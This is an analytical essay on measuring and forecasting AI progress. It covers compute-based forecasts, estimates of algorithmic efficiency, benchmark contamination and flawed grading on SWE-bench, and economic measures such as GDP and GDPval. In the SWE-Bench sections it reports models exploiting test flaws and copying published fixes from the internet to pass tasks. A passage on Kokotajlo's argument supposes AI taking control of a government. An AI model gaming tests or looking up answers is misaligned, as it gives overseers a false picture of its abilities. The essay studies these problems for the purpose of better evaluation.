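| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| $10^{28}$ FLOP | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| $10^{30}$ FLOP | 13% | 20% | 27% |

His figure of around 20 per cent therefore corresponds to the top of his range for the starting point. The bottom of the range gives 16 per cent, so a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the starting point changes the answer by only 4 percentage points. He then halves 20 per cent to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this conservative, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

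The upper limit matters more than the starting point. If finding an algorithm as good as the brain's takes at most $10^{35}$ FLOP, the chance of finding one by 2030, with a starting point of $10^{30}$, is 60 per cent instead of 20. Erdil's own condition is that evolution needed "much less" than $10^{45}$, which favours a lower limit. But engineers may search less efficiently than evolution did, and much of their compute has gone into training products instead of looking for new algorithms. The calculation also assumes that each tenfold step is equally likely to be the one that finds the algorithm, and hardly any result short of human-level AI would show whether that is right. A sudden improvement on ARC-AGI-2, for example, would not change the calculation.

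The argument therefore works much better as a reply to Hanson than as a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. It shows that a lack of hardware no longer rules out human-level AI, and that a system's poor results today are weak evidence that a task will take centuries to automate.

### One wrong rate in a larger forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* from 2020, is old enough that people can check some of its inputs. It compared the compute that artificial general intelligence might need with the compute that developers would have. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes how Cotra averaged five guesses about the requirement, most of them based on brains or evolution. She then projected spending, the price of computation and improvements in algorithms. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

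Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the review uses a later estimate of 200 per cent, which is a tripling each year. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had assumed.

On a logarithmic scale, that difference in growth rate matters more than the choice of target. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to cover as twelve orders of magnitude, or $10^{12}$. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. Making the target ten times higher would add less than two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. Much of the early criticism concerned Cotra's anchors, but an error of several orders of magnitude in the anchors would have distorted the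 estimate less than the error in the rate.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She reduced that rate because she expected progress to be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark.

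John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030. The review notes that this matches current opinion, though that does not make it right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early critic, had objected that an unforeseen kind of system might make the calculation irrelevant. The review judges that no such shift has happened so far and that the trend in inputs has been surprisingly smooth.

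### When training compute and ability part company

Since inputs have been this regular, they might serve as progress metrics. Training compute has no maximum, so it can't saturate, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If that continues until 2030, the largest runs will use about 3,000 times as much compute as they do now.

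Until 2025, training compute also ranked OpenAI's main models correctly, because each generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue this pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Ranking the two models by training compute alone would therefore put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

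The reason is how OpenAI used the compute. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training improves its behaviour and skills after that. Until late 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more on pre-training than on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so productive that developers could cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training to match what used to take $200 million.

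Like GPT-5, though less extremely, most leading models used much less compute than the growth trend implied. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, which would multiply it by 56 over the period. Yet most of the best models from that time, including o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, used more than three times as much but wasn't clearly better than its rivals.

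Ho and colleagues estimate that tripling compute raises capability by about 0.18 units on the fitted scale described earlier, if nothing else changes. Capability rose by 0.91 units from GPT-4 to o3. More compute in the final training run therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain, though the 0.18 estimate is uncertain.

The answer also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total also depends on whether it includes the large model's compute.

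Developers of closed models seldom publish any of these figures, so compute is hardest to use as a metric for the models that people most want to measure. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but there seems to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra that would let outsiders check this. The other leading closed models of 2026 also seem to lack public estimates.

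### How fast the compute requirement falls

Whatever compute doesn't explain, researchers usually call algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues start from the relation

$$C = k\log F + b,$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ its training compute, $k$ the return to more compute, and $b$ the quality of everything else. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

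Estimating $k$ requires models of different sizes with the same algorithms and data. The estimate uses three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives a factor of about 6. But because $k$ divides the exponent, halving $k$ squares the factor. The separate families gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range was from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

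Other estimates vary even more, and those in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* have error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some studies fit a line to a few models that reach the same score, so one or two unusual models can produce absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. Others use more elaborate statistics, which need stronger assumptions. One statistical model relied on the assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

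There may also be no single figure for gains in algorithmic efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without various later improvements. Most of these individually saved less than half the compute. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold.

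The exception was the change from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the compute of 2023 models and get a total compute saving of 3,360-fold, nearly all of it from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and data.

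If a new design saves more compute at larger scales, efficiency can appear to improve without any further invention. Suppose the design reduces the compute needed 10-fold on a run of $10^{18}$ FLOP and 100-fold on a run of $10^{20}$. A developer who adopts it and then only builds bigger models will record a tenfold gain in efficiency between the two runs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of the same series of Transformers improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with slightly simpler Transformers. A figure for algorithmic progress therefore needs a stated reference model and scale.

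Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and below $10^{17}$ for LSTMs, while the conclusions rely on extrapolating to $10^{23}$. The curves could easily bend over that range. However, any difference in slope is enough to produce the dependence on the reference model.

### Data and the trouble with loss

The term "algorithmic progress" may also be inaccurate. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers have gained more from better training data than from better algorithms, although he thinks algorithms have begun to contribute more. Better data could explain large reductions in training compute. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but the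 gain disappears if we count the compute used to train the teacher.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han ran a direct test. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so here too the gains didn't multiply. The experiments may understate the value of better recipes because they used small models, and many recipe improvements exist to keep very large training runs from failing.

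Patel and Han couldn't compare these models by loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, because they were changing the text itself. A model usually has a lower loss on text like its training data. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so they used the same division throughout. Loss is a precise and useful measure within one developer's series of models when the data and tokens stay the same, but it often isn't comparable between developers.

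Using benchmark scores instead made the results depend again on which tests were chosen. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, one newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest scale, though it predicted educational web text better. Models trained on a collection of text that included code, patents and legal opinions did worse than models trained on ordinary web pages. This may be because the benchmarks hardly test such material, and a coding test might well have reversed the order.

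The estimates discussed so far differ partly because they hold different things constant.

| Estimate | What has to stay the same | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at a 2012 level | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, compared with an LSTM | 2.1-fold |
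| Ho and colleagues | Capability on a fitted scale | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Capability, with post-training included | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Averaging these rows would make little sense. A forecaster who cares about today's leading models should probably give more weight to the last two, since the others leave out most of the recent gains from post-training. However, the last two are also the least certain.

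### What a slowdown in compute would do

Input measures are most useful when the input growth behind a trend in results is about to slow. Extending a straight line through past time horizons assumes that compute will keep growing as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending up to 2030. In this illustrative scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay is longer for higher reliability.

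Such a slowdown is plausible. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, and estimated that AI chips already took up about 15 per cent of chip factories' capacity. At that share, fewer than three doublings would use all of it. AI progress might slow two or three years after compute growth does.

Forecasts based on effective compute would probably understate the effect. They usually multiply compute growth by efficiency growth, as if the two were independent. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the efficiency gain comes from scaling up. Their figure of 63 per cent a year applies when compute grows about fourfold a year. If efficiency rises as a power of compute, only doubling compute each year would reduce the gain to about 27 per cent, even if researchers were as inventive as before.

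Data could also become the limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether developers would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress but probably not stop it. If that is wrong, compute could keep growing while AI capabilities barely improve.

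People can also game input metrics. A developer who wanted to impress investors with a large training run could train for longer on poor data. One who wanted to stay below a legal limit on training compute could have a large model write the data for a small one, and report only the compute used to train the small one. Efficiency figures are even easier to inflate, because they depend on a capability score. If developers tune small models to a benchmark, the compute needed for a given score falls, even if the compute needed for the underlying ability doesn't. Epoch AI thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fastest estimates, since some of the models' gains carry over to other tasks.

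## Checking whether optimisation has broken the measure

Training towards a benchmark usually raises a model's score and makes the model somewhat better, so the score alone can't show how much of the gain is real. Five checks help: looking for leaked questions, re-testing on new ones, auditing the grading, comparing scores on public and private test sets, and finding out how many results went unreported.

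### Looking for leaked questions

The simplest check is to search the training text for the test questions. Outsiders can't do this for closed models, and the search misses any question that appears in different words. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a leak with no matching words, where the question is new but its source was in the training text, so a model can recall the answer without working it out.

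Testers who can't see the training text can look for signs in a model's answers that it has memorised the questions. In one method, they hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model can work out the right answer from knowledge of the subject, but not which wrong answers the setter chose. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The paper suggests that patterns among the options may have made some of the new questions guessable too, so a few correct guesses don't prove that a model saw the questions in training.

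Reproducing a test item word for word is stronger evidence that a model saw it in training. In February 2026 OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI system fixes reported faults in public software projects. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human-written fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so when given only the identifier. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

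*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how leaked questions affect benchmark scores. Across 20 benchmarks, the study found that some base models (models straight after pre-training) could reproduce complete questions and answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. This probably overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it also remembers.

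Finding no leaked answers proves little, because detection methods are unreliable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies that found none that was consistently reliable. Apparent memorisation can also have other causes. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that models are better at naming the file that needs fixing on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks. People picked that benchmark's tasks for their clear descriptions, which may be why the right file is easier to find. The paper's own audit of nine benchmark set-ups found many ways for answers to leak but fewer confirmed leaks.

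### Re-testing on new questions

Re-testing a model on new questions measures how much its score depends on the original ones, and doesn't require detecting leaks. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, using a newly written counterpart called GSM1k.

*CoEval* (2026) deliberately created a leak by training a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then compared that model with GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, on those questions and on 100 new ones.

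| Model | 200 public questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% |

Memorising put the small model ahead of GPT-4o-mini on the public questions, but it fell behind again on the new ones. GPT-4o-mini's 7-point lead on those 100 new questions could easily be chance. Training raised the small model's score by 37.5 points on the public questions and 21 on the new ones, so more than half of the improvement carried over.

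Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can make them harder. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports this effect on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Even models with no deliberate exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from every other model's drop. After this correction, models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked questions still showed an average drop of 19 points, while models trained only on legitimate material showed none.

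The method missed models trained on the reworded questions themselves. Newly written questions detected those models, because they scored 33 points lower on the new questions than on the reworded ones. *Benchmark Contamination* also recommends deciding how to alter the questions before scoring anything. Otherwise, a tester could try many alterations and report whichever made a rival look worst.

### Auditing the grader

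Poor grading can make a model look better or worse than it is, and SWE-bench has had both problems. The original 2023 benchmark took tasks from 12 open-source projects and graded each AI fix with the software tests written for the human fix. Some of those tests rejected correct answers. In 2024 OpenAI worked with professional developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

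By February 2026 progress on these tasks had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks turned out to have serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One test, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not specified in the task.

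The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models tended to fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts it to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. If the 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest achievable score would be 83.6 per cent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Much of the slowdown may therefore have come from flaws in the benchmark.

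But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised when the setting was added to the software. Overly strict tests like this penalise a model that works only from the task description and favour one that has memorised the original fix, so leaked solutions raise scores more than they would with fairer tests.

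OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that the change might suit OpenAI, because a leaked benchmark can make its rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples of the flaws and the leaked fixes, so readers can check its conclusions.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced the new benchmark, which was designed to be harder and less prone to leaks. The public tasks come from software whose licences make companies less likely to train on it, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's checks did find fewer leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The best score rose from 23.3 per cent at launch, by GPT-5, to 80.3 per cent eight months later.

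In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4 per cent), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the flaw the engineers chose most often was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Another 25 per cent or so had other flaws, most of which could make a correct fix fail. A system that failed all of these could score at most about 75 per cent, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing requirements, or remembered or found the published fixes.

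Looking up the answers was common. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied published fixes from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked its access, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 16 points on the full benchmark. METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute have also found that models sometimes exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task, which is why METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so far apart.

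Dan and colleagues then employed 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours to repair the benchmark. They never rewrote an instruction to match a wrong test. When they changed an instruction after an audit, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66 per cent). That is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but it includes 223 tasks for which they changed only the grading files. The other 257 are 35 per cent of the benchmark, close to the engineers' figure in OpenAI's audit.

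Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were ones that every system the researchers tried had failed in the old version. All the leading systems could now solve 15 of those 18. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 per cent without internet access. Models may still have memorised fixes during training, since the code is public and older than the models. Even so, the results suggest that the old benchmark hid some real ability and also credited models with answers they had looked up.

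It also left little room to measure further progress. Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks, on which systems score between 52.9 and 98.0 per cent, but even these can't separate the top four. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) deals with leaks from public code by introducing 100 tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark, but notes that the best systems already score close together at the top of other benchmarks built this way.

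### Comparing public and private scores

Developers can't train directly on questions they have never seen, so a private set of questions is a useful check on a public one. SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set comes from 11 projects, a held-out set from another 12, and a commercial set from 18 private projects owned by startups. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, describes the commercial set as harder than the public one.

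A lower score on the private set, which uses company code, is weak evidence of leaks because that code may simply be more difficult. Whether both scores rise together is more informative. Suppose one model scores 40 per cent on the public set and 30 per cent on the private set, and its successor scores 70 and 35. The public score has risen by 30 points and the private score by only 5, so most of the gain hasn't carried over. If the successor had instead scored 70 and 58, the remaining gap might just be due to the private tasks being a little harder.

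A better design is to write all the questions together and choose at random which ones to keep private. The two sets should then be about equally hard, so a large gap between the scores would most likely come from leaks or tuning.

Private questions also lose value with use. Bean and colleagues compare a popular benchmark to a validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. A developer who keeps whichever methods score best will gradually fit the models to the test, even if no questions leak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing questions regularly, monthly in some cases, and having organisations other than the leading AI companies run the tests.

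### Counting the results that nobody reported

A test without fixed questions can still give a misleading score if developers choose which results to publish. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes one such test, the popular public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

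*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately, then withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Readers can't correct for this luck unless they know how many versions the company tried.

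One defence of private testing is that a released model keeps collecting votes, which should gradually correct a lucky rating. This works if the public votes are for the same version and the operator excludes the earlier votes. More votes would not correct the rating of a model tuned to voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that training on even a limited amount of extra Arena data can more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests. Such a model may be better at answering Arena users' requests but no better at anything else.

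### When the ranking is still right

If a leak adds ten points to every model's score, the models' ranking doesn't change, and many readers need only the ranking. To test how often this happens, Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 publicly released models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972.

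The method could detect uneven leaks when they were large. When Xiao and Cheng added some models that had been deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, one fell 17 places on the reworded version and another fell 10. In a simulation, the ranking didn't change much until half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions. Few of the public models showed any sign of such an advantage.

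Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Flawed benchmarks may have been so useful partly because inflated scores can still show researchers which of two methods is better, provided that both scores are inflated by about the same amount.

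However, a high correlation across 47 very different models does not rule out errors in ranking the best ones. By the usual formula for rank correlation, 0.972 means that models typically move about three places, which is enough to change which one comes first. The models were also fairly old and openly released, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Qin and colleagues' more recent work did find changes in the ranking, so the reassuring result may not apply to today's models.

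A test can also rank models correctly but give a misleading trend. If every model released in one year has seen 10 per cent of the test and every model released the next year has seen 30 per cent, the ranking within each year may be right, but the rise in scores between the years would exaggerate progress. This kind of leak matters less to someone choosing a model than to someone forecasting progress.

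### Whether automated research would chase its own metrics

AI developers increasingly use AI to do their research, which could speed up optimisation against whatever they measure. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would therefore not quickly produce a system that outperforms people at everything. An AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would seem to be approaching that level, but would mostly be getting better at its own tests.

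Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, so skill in AI research won't automatically bring skill in other fields. Reed also argues that for most work, developers have plenty of writing about the job but few records of people doing it. Language models have read a lot of advice about the board game Dominion, for example, and can write well about strategy without playing well. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself. Reed thinks a data centre can't simulate the missing practice, because the results depend on what voters, customers and markets will do.

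As evidence, Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench answers that pass automatic grading. (He attributes the grading to AI, but SWE-bench uses software tests.) This shows that the scores overstate how much of the work is usable, but not that higher scores are worthless. If maintainers accepted half of the passing answers at every score level, a rise in the score from 20 to 80 per cent would still raise the share of usable answers from 10 to 40 per cent. Reed's conclusion holds only if the accepted share falls as scores rise, and a single figure can't show whether it does.

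Optimising for an imperfect test can also teach real skills. The small model in *CoEval* improved on new questions on the same subject, even though its training was pure memorisation. That result doesn't address Reed's doubt that skills will transfer between fields, such as from programming to running a company. He argues that AI companies would have demonstrated such transfer by now if current training methods produced it. This is a reasonable ground for doubt but weak evidence that transfer won't happen.

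Automated researchers could also improve the tests. OpenAI says that better models have made flaws in benchmarks easier to find. Dan and colleagues studied AI systems' failed attempts and found 39 faulty tasks that their other audit had missed. Engineers still had to judge whether the repairs were correct. In mathematics and programming, an AI system may be able to do that checking itself. It can't check a business strategy in the same way, because nobody knows the right answer until customers respond.

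*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) warns that benchmarks feed directly into what models are trained to maximise, with no person in between to slow the process. This is not true of all current benchmarks, since developers can keep test questions out of training. It better describes a fully automated laboratory, where the same system could choose the training methods, run the tests and keep whatever raised the score.

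Reed's argument is strongest for a laboratory cut off from the world, but AI companies sell their models to many customers, whose use can show what works. Reed expects progress to come from this kind of deployment, so his argument is more about how fast AI can improve in isolation than about how capable it can become. Goodhart's law can also affect feedback from users, as it did with Chatbot Arena, whose votes also come from users.

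Another reply is that automated researchers might invent a system that learns new jobs very quickly after release, and so needs little practice beforehand. Reed answers that the researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test methods on. New games, programming languages and mathematical problems might provide enough variety to find a good method, but nobody has shown that the method would work in fields where feedback is slower and less certain.

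Developers could test Reed's prediction by setting aside tasks from fields they aren't trying to improve, and never using the results to make training decisions. If he is right, scores on those tasks should fall further behind the benchmark scores as AI does more of the research.

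## Checking the measure against real work and economic output

Held-out tasks can show whether a skill carries over to other tests, but not whether anyone gets more work done. To check that, a forecaster has to choose an outcome, such as the number of projects a firm finishes, and record the metric before the outcome is known. If the metric predicts the outcome better than a simple guess, it deserves some trust.

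Economic outcomes can take years to appear, which makes it hard to check a metric against them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, call adoption rates and growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. If firms need two years to put a new system to use, output in December 2026 reflects the AI of December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. With a lag that long, flat output is weak evidence against a rising metric, and the metric may have saturated by the time the economic effects appear.

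### Whether output would give any warning

Some forecasters have nevertheless defined their milestones by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual arrival of very powerful AI. World output would have to double within four years (about 19 per cent growth a year) before it first doubled within one year.

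*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that people who worry about AI need to foresee the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than faster economic growth. AI capabilities would cause both, but the two may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose the abilities that speed up the economy arrive in year 5 and take four years to spread, while those that let an AI system take control of a government arrive in year 6 and take one year to have that effect. The point of no return then comes in year 7, and growth doesn't pick up until year 9, too late to serve as a warning.

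Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might be the slower of the two. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the whole economy may also require new factories, and rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. His historical example is European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output didn't really accelerate until around 1850.

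He doesn't claim to know whether faster growth or the point of no return will come first, and says that growth could also speed up years before the point of no return. He claims only that the two are loosely connected. In a forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first.

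One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so it should produce some extra growth before it causes a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate about 30 per cent of human tasks, and that by then it might also be capable of causing a disaster. The 30 per cent is a guess, but the reply doesn't depend much on the exact number. He thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than GDP. Share prices can react before AI is widely adopted, but they also reflect investors' forecasts, so a forecaster who relies on them is partly copying other people's guesses.

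### What output includes that tests leave out

GDP has the advantage of being concrete, already measured and hard for an AI developer to game. A company can tune a model to a benchmark, but it can't raise a country's output much unless customers find the model worth paying for. Output also depends on every bottleneck between a capable model and a finished product, including those test designers didn't think of.

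AI tests leave out much of what real work involves. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* points out that people test AI on passing the bar exam instead of practising law. Nobody gives a chatbot an underperforming team to sort out or a class of eight-year-olds to manage. A commenter replied that the obstacle is mostly access, and that a model with a company's emails and chat history might diagnose a failing team quite well. Until somebody grants that access, the work doesn't get done, which affects economic output but not test scores.

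Output can also stay low for reasons unrelated to capability. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, even if the tools become very capable. Such rules matter for forecasting living standards, but they make output a less reliable measure of what AI can do.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, that AI "could readily" perform. This avoids the adoption delay, but it still counts tasks. Someone has to judge what AI could readily do, and the 2022 weights leave out work that doesn't exist yet.

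### Acemoglu's forecast

Economists can also forecast output from such a count. Erdil breaks down a well-known example, a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Language models could automate about 20 per cent of US tasks, weighted by wages, and doing so would be worth the cost for about 23 per cent of those. That leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. Acemoglu assumes that AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 30 per cent, and labour is about half of their total cost, so the saving on each is about 15 per cent. The effect on output is then

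$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.15 = 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Erdil's own version gives 0.8 per cent, because he treats a 15 per cent cut in cost as a 17.6 per cent rise in productivity. Spread over a decade, either figure would be too small to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of economic growth.

The 23 per cent is the least certain of these numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, and it should rise as AI gets cheaper. If all the exposed tasks became worth automating, the gain would be 3 per cent.

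Erdil objects more to the 20 per cent figure, because it fixes the list of tasks at roughly what AI could already do. He considers the forecast reasonable if AI only brings better versions of current language models, but he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that AI can't yet do at all. Frey and Osborne made the same mistake in 2013, when they assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could set out as rules for every contingency. Deep learning proved them wrong within a decade.

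The objection is convincing about what AI will be able to do, but growth also depends on how much firms save and how soon. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) estimates that people can do about 35 per cent of all tasks in the US economy remotely. If AI took over all of these remote tasks within ten years but saved only 15 per cent on each, output would rise by about 5 per cent. That is nearly eight times Acemoglu's figure, but only about half a per cent a year. A much larger effect would need bigger savings, or AI that speeds up invention itself, and we can't judge how likely either is from a list of today's tasks.

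### GDPval and the work of professionals

Tests built from actual work are closer to paid work than exam-style benchmarks are, and they give results much sooner than GDP does. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take people about seven hours on average.

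For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without labels, and choose the better one or call it a tie. In the first results, in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

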